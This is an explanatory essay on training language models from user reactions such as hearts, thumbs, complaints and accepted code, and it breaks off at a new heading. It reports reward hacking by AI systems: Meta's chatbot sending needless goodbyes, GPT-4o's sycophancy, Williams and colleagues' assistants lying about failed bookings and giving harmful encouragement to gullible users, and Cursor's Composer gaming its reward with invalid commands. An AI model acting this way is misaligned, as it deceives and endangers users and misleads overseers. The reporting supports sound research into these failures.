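Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured how severe this problem can be. They collected a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, and tried to use them to predict how other configurations would score on the same prompts. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$ for weights $w_i$, is the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative as the weighted log. Changing only the system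 prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, reduced it to 0.6% of the log, or about 30 answers. Switching to a larger Llama model reduced it to 0.7%. Even for an identical copy of the original model, it was 26% instead of 100%, because the hosting service reported unreliable probabilities.

With these weights, Landesberg and Narayan ranked two configurations correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Accuracy rose only to 47% when they smoothed the weights until the effective sample size exceeded 80%. Smoothing stops a few answers from dominating, but it doesn't add answers missing from the logs. Only 19 to 49% of the logged answers resembled what the changed configurations would typically write, and they show that this share shrinks exponentially as answers get longer.

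Landesberg and Narayan had more success generating new answers with each configuration. They scored these answers with a cheap AI judge, calibrated on a small set of trusted scores, and ranked the configurations correctly 94% of the time. A company could do the same with its logs by training a judge on users' reactions and applying it to new answers, as Peng and colleagues did with WildChat. The judge can still be wrong about answers unlike those in the log. Landesberg and Narayan's judge, for example, overrated a deliberately unhelpful configuration by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their trusted scores also came from GPT-5, so the experiment didn't include the problems that make clicks unreliable.

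Weighting can work when a system chooses among a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies it to a health coach's choice of tool and conversational style, ignoring the exact words. The researchers capped weights at 50, and at most 0.29% of them reached the cap. For satisfaction ratings, they also divided by an estimate of how likely the user was to leave a rating, so the weights correct for both problems. That estimate was only moderately good. Given one turn with a rating and one without, it scored the rated turn higher 71% of the time.

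*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses similar weights to refit a reward model as the policy changes, emphasizing comparisons between answers the policy still gives. This needs no new labels, but the weights become unstable again if the policy moves far from the model that wrote the answers. This instability is another reason to train on recent logs and change the assistant in small steps.

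### Is the feedback noisy, or the judge?

Follow-up messages are more common than clicks, but researchers disagree about whether models can learn much from them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena. Even finding the feedback was hard. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any.

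Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. A company that labelled praised responses "desirable" would reward some of the behaviour that safety training tries to remove.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints helps. They gave GPT-4o-mini 20,000 requests that had led to complaints and had it write new answers, either with the complaint in view or from the request alone. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate these answers. For comparison, they used KTO to train the same models on the original answers, labelled by whether the user had praised or complained. MTBench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 judged both. These are the results for WildChat:

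| Training data | Vicuna, MTBench | Mistral, MTBench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, labelled by praise or complaint (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

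Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped both Vicuna and Mistral on MTBench but hurt both on WildBench, where Mistral lost 20 points. With LMSYS conversations, this helped only Vicuna on MTBench and again hurt both models on WildBench.

The KTO row is a rare test of unpaired labels taken from users' own reactions. Labels alone raised Mistral's scores considerably, but they barely changed Vicuna's MTBench score and slightly lowered its WildBench score. The row can't be compared directly with the ones below it, because those models were trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini, while the KTO models were trained on older models' answers.

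Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. That fits how they built the training data. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the trained model sees only the first message and learns to answer it with a vegan recipe.

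Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and the AI judges are at fault. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the answers, both with and without the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

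Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions side by side, it tended to choose the one written without the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, it chose that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. In the rest, it chose the unfixed answer or declared a tie.

A second, better-controlled experiment used good answers that had been damaged on purpose. One told the user to delete every account in a database instead of only the inactive ones. Explaining how to fix the error raised the share of successful repairs by 9 points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller. Saying only that something was wrong raised it by 3 and 10 points, respectively. A bare thumbs-down therefore provided about a third of the benefit of a full explanation, at least for a model that could look at the answer again.

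This experiment also suggests why judges miss the repairs. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 88% of the time if it could have found the error itself, but only 72% if it couldn't. Revisions made without feedback also changed the style more, which may have influenced the judge's choices. If so, an AI judge is least able to recognise the value of feedback where feedback helps most.

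The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks. People checked Gemini's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem, and their agreement with it was 0.81 for the damaged answers but only 0.24 for real complaints, where 0 is chance. The rise from 70% to 89% depends on this barely confirmed measure. The two tests also measure different things, because the first judge saw the complaint and checked whether the revision addressed it, while the second saw only the original request. For example, a recipe made vegan in response to a complaint would easily pass the first test but have no advantage in the second.

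Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to remove such cases by keeping only complaints that would apply to anyone who made the same request. They used an AI model to classify the complaints, and 47.9% qualified. The rest might help an assistant adapt to one person but would mislead it if it applied them to everyone.

They also revised answers without training any model on the feedback, though they expect the benefit to carry over to training. Their criticism of judges could explain part of what Liu and colleagues found, since judges are likely to miss more repairs on harder requests, but it is unlikely to account for a loss of 20 points. A fair test would be to train a model on complaints that apply to everyone and have people with relevant expertise check its answers.

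### Star ratings at an online shop

In an earlier experiment, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used explicit ratings from real eBay customers, with discouraging results. Customers could give machine translations of product titles one to five stars. The dataset had 148,000 ratings of about 69,000 titles, and half of the titles averaged five stars.

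Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same translations, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). Customers gave one title about bean seeds an average of one star, while the experts rated it 4.66. The customers may have been rating the product, the picture or the seller. But the experts also hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so part of the mismatch came from the rating task itself.

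The researchers trained a translation model on the ratings and measured its BLEU score, which counts how many words and phrases a translation shares with one written by a person. The model scored 28.38 before training and 28.19 after. It also scored 28.19 when they trained it on ratings shuffled at random among the translations, so the real ratings helped no more than random ones.

Imitating the logged translations helped far more, raising the score to 34.47. But this was because the model saw many product titles, which its earlier training had lacked. Training on only the five-star translations gave 34.35, and training on a random selection of the same size gave 34.16. The difference was not significant.

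Searches were more useful. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for using words from the search query in its translation. Its translations then contained 68% of the query words, compared with 63% for imitation alone, and the BLEU score rose slightly, to 34.52. A customer who types "candado" for a bicycle lock shows which word they use without having to judge a translation, and the click mainly links that query to a title.

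These results come from short titles and an older kind of translation system. eBay gave customers no instructions on what the stars meant. It also showed only the system's best translation, so the log contained no alternatives and inverse-propensity weighting was impossible, though most chat assistants vary their answers more.

### Learning from reactions every night

Small errors in reading feedback can also build up if a model keeps learning from its own work. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that shopped for simulated customers on WebShop, a mock online store. The model handled 30 requests a day, trained each night mainly on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful, and took a test scored from 0 to 100 each morning.

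When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed near that level, for a whole year in one run. When the model judged its own work and could see the customer's words, its average score over five year-long runs peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then used a separate, fixed model to interpret the customers' reactions. In one version of the experiment, customers were often polite when the assistant failed. One customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, although the assistant had bought them nothing. The model interpreted this as full approval. After one to three such mistakes on the first night, three of the five runs fell to scores between 0 and 3 and never recovered, because the assistant had learned to stop buying anything.

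A stricter reader first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of the attempts they had learned from were failures. The strict reader accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the judge knew the outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few attempts to learn from caused the decline.

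In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking. They thanked it sincerely, and the reader understood them correctly, but 80% of the conversations the reader accepted had failed. After a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on those conversations, its success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so bad feedback may explain only part of the fall. Each kind of training was run only three times.

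All the customers in these experiments were simulated, and on WebShop the assistant learned little more than to complete a purchase. Larger models may do better. Kongsilp proposes that future systems learn from what people do afterwards, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. Actions can show that a conversation failed even when the customer was polite, for example if they gave up without buying anything.

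## What happens when deployed models are trained on user outcomes?

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have trained models on how people used their live products and have published some of the results. Users mostly responded as the companies had hoped, with more hearts, clicks and accepted code. It is harder to tell whether users were better off. The chatbots also became more flattering or too quick to say goodbye, while the coding tools developed faults that their makers noticed and fixed. Both chatbot companies combined users' reactions with other rewards, so neither case shows the effects of training on reactions alone.

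### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to add a heart to it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the chatbot to earn more hearts. Meta could instead have used thumbs-up clicks, the tone of the user's next message, or whether the user came back the next day. It wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as good or bad, and correlated with long-term satisfaction.

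New users' feedback on their first day correlated with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These effects are small. For a user with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 52%. People who give hearts may also have liked the chatbot more to begin with, and staying is a form of engagement, which can increase while users benefit less.

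Users give a heart to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million conversations, chosen so that 10% had hearts. The classifier treated the other 900,000 as negative examples, so an excellent answer counted the same as a bad one if the reader closed the app without leaving a heart.

The classifier reads up to ten turns of the conversation and estimates the probability that the latest answer will get a heart. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time, but it distinguished true answers from false ones poorly. It also marked down refusals, including justified ones, because users seldom give them hearts. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on a separate safety reward.

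Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts. Meta could therefore use the score to predict whether a new version would get more hearts than the last. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the classifier remains once a model is trained to raise the classifier's score. The test also compares predicted hearts only with actual hearts, so it doesn't show whether responses that earn more hearts are better in other ways.

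Han and colleagues separately tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. Using Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons, they trained one model on pairs and another on one answer from each pair, labelled good or bad. The second was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. Unlike heart reactions, the good and bad labels in this test were equally common on easy and hard prompts.

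For the live trial, the researchers started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and gave it three rewards. The heart classifier supplied one. Reward models for helpfulness and safety supplied the others, and both had learned from annotators' preference pairs. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts. The model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Three versions differed only in the weight on hearts:

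| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The baseline would earn about 1,000 hearts per million answers, the moderate version about 97 more, and the aggressive version about 280 more. The moderate version's gain of about 10% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%.

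Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so the differences in score are more meaningful. The moderate version's drop of 0.07 implies that the baseline's answer would win about 52% of comparisons against it, and the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 implies about 56%. An independent judge might find a larger loss, since all three versions were trained on the helpfulness reward.

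The extra goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version wished them a wonderful day and said goodbye, and repeated this after each further message. Answers stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

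Han and colleagues saw this repetitive behaviour only in the aggressive version and considered the moderate one a reasonable balance. Yet the moderate version showed about 60% of the aggressive version's rise in goodbyes and only about a third of its gain in hearts. A lower weight limited the loss of helpfulness much more than it limited the rise in goodbyes. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

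Every version in the trial kept the helpfulness and safety reward models at full weight, so the trial shows that hearts can supplement preference data but doesn't test whether they can replace it. Helpfulness fell even though a reward model trained on annotators' judgments was rewarding it, so it would probably have fallen further with hearts alone.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models improved over many versions in live use. The developers built classifiers to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation. In a small study, both classifiers ranked models much as the developers' preference reward model did. But after a failed experiment with one version, the developers judged the classifiers unsuitable as a direct reward for online reinforcement learning.

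The developers found four biases. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the classifier favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the kind of request. This is the prompt-difficulty problem that defenders of comparisons warn about. Finally, the classifiers gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had been in earlier turns. The developers now use the classifiers only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers.

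### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

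OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company still describes the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

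A small shift in the reward weights is enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 3 points higher on the reward from clicks. The flattering answer is 0.2 points behind overall when the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.2 points ahead when they are 0.7 and 0.3.

OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or a version of the update without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed. But the teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025).

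Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company then tried it on a small share of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. This trial couldn't serve as an independent check on a model trained on users' reactions, because users who reward flattery in training also reward it in the trial.

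Some of the staff who chat with each model before release said that this one's behaviour felt slightly off, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to its over-the-top validation. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because users had liked it. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to add such a test, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

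The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because the restored version, from March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases don't show how much training on user reactions contributed, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

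OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on user feedback in a different format before the April update. The Wall Street Journal's account, which Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method that OpenAI called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and their choices became training data. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which also ranks models by people's choices between two answers. Some staff warned that overusing the signal could make the model unsafe.

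Preference pairs from users therefore helped make GPT-4o popular, and OpenAI later added a reward based on single clicks. If the Journal's sources are right, unpaired labels can't fully explain the model's sycophancy. The more likely cause is that users supplied the judgements in both formats.

OpenAI continued to use this data. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that in December 2025 the company's chief executive asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". One person who had worked on GPT-4o called the signals' effect on daily use a "wow" bump. OpenAI says it has limited their influence on training and balances them with expert review.

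### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated users to study what a model learns when thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are the only reward. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been safety-trained. The model talked to the simulated users, another language model generated their ratings, and KTO updated the first model on those ratings. The researchers repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

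They chose settings where they expected trouble. In one, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

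In other settings, the model learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and also in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers found similar behaviour with a different training method, and they attribute it to the feedback rather than to KTO.

It seems unrealistic that everyone would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some users gullible in the therapy-like conversations. The model could read each user's background, which for gullible users implied that they were easily convinced or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with the rest. This also happened when the backgrounds didn't reveal who was gullible, as long as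 gullible users' backgrounds differed in some way from the others'.

A large majority of sensible users offers little protection, because a model can treat gullible users differently. Suppose 2% of users are gullible, and encouraging a bad habit raises the average rating by 0.5 among them and lowers it by 0.5 among everyone else. A model that encouraged everybody would lower the overall average by 0.48. A model that encouraged only the gullible users would raise it by 0.01, so training favours it over a model that encourages nobody. A company that watched its average ratings would barely notice the change.

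One of the two safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was to mix public safety datasets into the training, splitting the preference pairs into good and bad examples. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's results on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give a developer false confidence. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, as the trained model scored the same as the original when 2% of users were gullible.

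The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked well in every setting. In the booking test, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. In the therapy-like setting, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be harmful from borderline ones that got through.

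Experiments with simulated users can't show how often this would happen in a real product. They give better evidence of how little is needed to cause it, which matters because a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to reward almost anything. Williams and colleagues also point out that, regardless of skill, users are easier to target individually than paid annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share, but a user's own messages can reveal what that particular person will reward.

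### Clicks on advertisements

Some products record an outcome closer to the purpose of the text. For example, Meta offers a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's copy, and the advertiser wants people to click on the ad. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on past clicks and tested it with paying advertisers.

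An ad's click rate depends on the product, the picture and the audience as well as the wording. The researchers used ads for which advertisers had already tried several human-written texts with everything else held constant. For each pair of texts within an ad, they marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred and the other as rejected. This cancels the effect of a popular product, just as comparing two answers to one prompt cancels the prompt's difficulty. They also trained a reward model to predict each text's click rate without pairs, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. The best data for this task were therefore preference pairs built from users' clicks.

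These pairs are also much less noisy than one person's choice, since thousands of people may have seen each text. The researchers then trained a reward model and the language model in the standard way, but added a penalty for length because the language model tended to write texts that were too long.

For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 advertisers in the United States received either this model or one that had only learned to imitate good ads. Ads from the first group had a click rate of roughly 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the second, a relative gain of about 6.7% (with a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%). Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, though no more ads. This suggests that they liked its wording, even though the training had rewarded only clicks by readers.

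Jiang and colleagues report no hacking apart from the long texts. They trained on a single batch of old data, which limited how much the model could change to increase clicks. They also didn't measure every outcome that training might have made worse. Advertisers want sales, but sales were too rare to train on, and an exaggerated claim can get a click from someone who then buys nothing. Neither clicks nor sales measure whether the reader was glad to have seen the ad. The study compared this training with imitation, so it doesn't show whether training on annotators' preferences would have worked as well.

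### Accepted code and lasting edits

Cursor's editor suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains its model on these decisions. A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

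$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Labels on individual suggestions suit this decision because comparing two suggestions wouldn't show whether either was worth the interruption. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The system handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so the model always learns from reactions to its own recent suggestions, which avoids much of the trouble with old logs. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$) but had far fewer bad ones to dismiss.

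Other makers of coding tools report similar gains. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more characters that programmers accepted and kept. Counting what people keep is useful because they may accept a suggestion and then delete it. Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* reports that training on programmers' behaviour improved results on the company's internal benchmark about as much as doubling the size of the model or the amount of training data.

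*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor used the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Composer had learned mainly in simulated coding environments, where the user is harder to simulate than the computer. Cursor therefore added training on live use, with a new version as often as every five hours. Each version has to pass a set of tests before release. Cursor reports, without margins of error, that in a trial with users the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

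Composer also learned two ways to cheat. One was to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The second trick was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward. Clarifying questions were rewarded too much in Composer and too little in the chat products, where users saved their thumbs and hearts for later messages. Neither kind of reward measured whether the request called for a question.

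### How closely the outcome tracks the benefit

The cases differ in what their rewards could miss and in how hard training pushed on them:

| System | Rewarded outcome | What it can miss | Strength of training | Reported side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts | False or unhelpful answers | Weight of 0.1 or 0.3, beside two other rewards | Goodbyes, fewer questions |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Thumbs | Flattery, bad advice | Undisclosed weight, beside other rewards | Sycophancy |
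| Williams and colleagues' assistants | Simulated thumbs | Hidden failures, later harm | Repeated rounds on thumbs alone | Lies, targeted encouragement |
| Meta's ad writer | Clicks | Sales, readers' interests | One round on old data | Overlong texts, before a penalty |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted suggestions | Bugs that appear later | New version about every two hours | None reported |
| Composer | Edits and users' reactions | Bugs that appear later | New version about every five hours | Broken commands, needless questions |

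The damage seems to depend more on what the outcome measures than on how hard the model is trained on it. Cursor trains on its users' reactions almost continuously and reports modest problems, while a single update was enough to spoil GPT-4o's behavior. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually tried to use it, and a faulty edit soon causes problems. Tapping a heart takes almost no effort and doesn't commit the user to anything, and bad advice about a quarrel may feel right for months.

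The failures also need different fixes. Composer issued broken commands that exploited a rule in Cursor's own software, and the users' judgements were not at fault. An engineer could correct the rule and keep learning from the same users. With GPT-4o, the software counted the clicks correctly, but people had clicked on flattery. To correct that, someone other than the user in the conversation has to judge the responses, such as an annotator, an expert tester or the author of a written standard. Meta's goodbyes fall somewhere between the two, because users did like those messages, but as the end of a conversation they had already decided to leave.

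Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because people who are trying to finish a job will object. But users can correct a model only for failures they notice before the product stops recording their feedback. The argument holds for an agent that stops writing code, but not for the booking assistant, whose users were pleased until they reached the airport. It may also fail for code with a security flaw that nobody finds for a year.

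The contrast between chat and code may have other causes. Programmers are experts in what they are asking for, and code comes with tests that a company can run before each release. Companies also choose which results to publish, and a company with a successful coding tool has little reason to publicize the tool's failures. None of the live trials included an independent measure of whether users benefited. Cursor could come closer by checking how often accepted code later caused a bug, and Meta by having experts grade a random sample of answers from all three versions.

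Longer tasks may improve the signal. Composer's users now react within about an hour, but Cursor expects future agents to work alone for several hours and return with finished work. Users will then judge the whole result, which is closer to what they wanted than any single edit. But there will be fewer judgements, and each will have to cover thousands of the agent's decisions.

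## Who would supply the data, and who could corrupt it

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor could train on heart reactions, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and accepted code suggestions because their own products had recorded them. If such records can replace preference datasets, developers will need fewer paid annotators, but they will need a popular product whose users allow training on their conversations. They will also learn from people nobody has vetted.

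### The price of a judgement

Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs from $1 to more than $10. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a series of reward models, reports $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project for about nine months. They spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week.

A label on a single item can cost less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of about $0.08 for each human label on TikTok comments that might contain hate speech. But a TikTok comment is much shorter than most chat answers, which probably explains much of the difference. An annotator who marks one answer still has to read the request and the answer, so switching from pairs to single labels would probably save a company no more than half the cost. Switching from annotators to users saves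 far more, because users give their reactions for free.

If a product gives a billion answers a day and users react to one in a thousand, about the rate at which Meta's users give hearts, it collects a million labels a day. The Skywork annotators would need more than six years to produce that many. But such a product can also collect pairs almost as cheaply, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, because the main extra cost is generating a second answer. Cost is therefore a good reason for a large company to collect feedback from users rather than annotators, but a weak reason to collect labels rather than pairs.

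A large volume of data may also be less useful than it seems. When the Skywork developers added 12 million unchecked pairs to a starting set, performance hardly improved, but it rose steadily once they curated the data. Human effort went into only a couple of per cent of the final pool but produced most of the gains. Free clicks would presumably need similar sorting, which costs money.

AI judges are the cheaper alternative for anyone without a large product. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared what the same money buys from people and from AI models. They estimated that a human preference pair costs $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. An AI-generated pair cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries, including writing the conversation and both answers. With $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human pairs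 or about 98,000 AI-generated helpfulness pairs.

They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data. AI-generated pairs brought most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending. On helpfulness, human pairs became competitive only at $13,000, where they beat the best AI-generated result for two of the three models. Human pairs never caught up on summaries. One Qwen model's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

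An AI judge also scored these results, and it may favour models that learned from another AI judge's choices. It agreed with two human annotators, both members of the research team, on 66 to 78% of a small sample. Even so, the comparison suggests that user logs can't compete with AI feedback on price alone, at least for a developer who would first have to build a popular product. Their advantage has to come from information that users have and an AI judge lacks, such as whether the landlord ever came to fix the boiler.

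### Who holds the logs

Paid annotation already favours large companies. Lambert writes that suppliers give priority to big or famous customers, that new buyers may struggle to get data quickly, and that standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish it. Some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

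Still, a small developer with enough money can hire annotators, whereas the owner of a product log may refuse to share it at any price. GitHub, for example, may share data from its coding assistant Copilot with Microsoft and other affiliates, but promises not to give the data to outside providers of AI models.

Academic and open developers therefore depend on conversations that people have made public or donated, in collections such as WildChat and ShareLM. ShareLM combines several open datasets and supplied the real complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied. These collections make independent research possible, but they are less useful for training because they mostly contain reactions to other developers' models, often old ones. A company with its own product gets new reactions to its latest model every day.

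Smaller companies could gain too, since unpaired labels would let them train on their own customer conversations. Ethayarajh and colleagues also hope that cheap labels will make it easier to give different groups different models. Developers without users, such as university groups and new companies, would be left out. They can afford AI feedback, but their models would learn to produce what the judging models rate highly.

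### What users agree to

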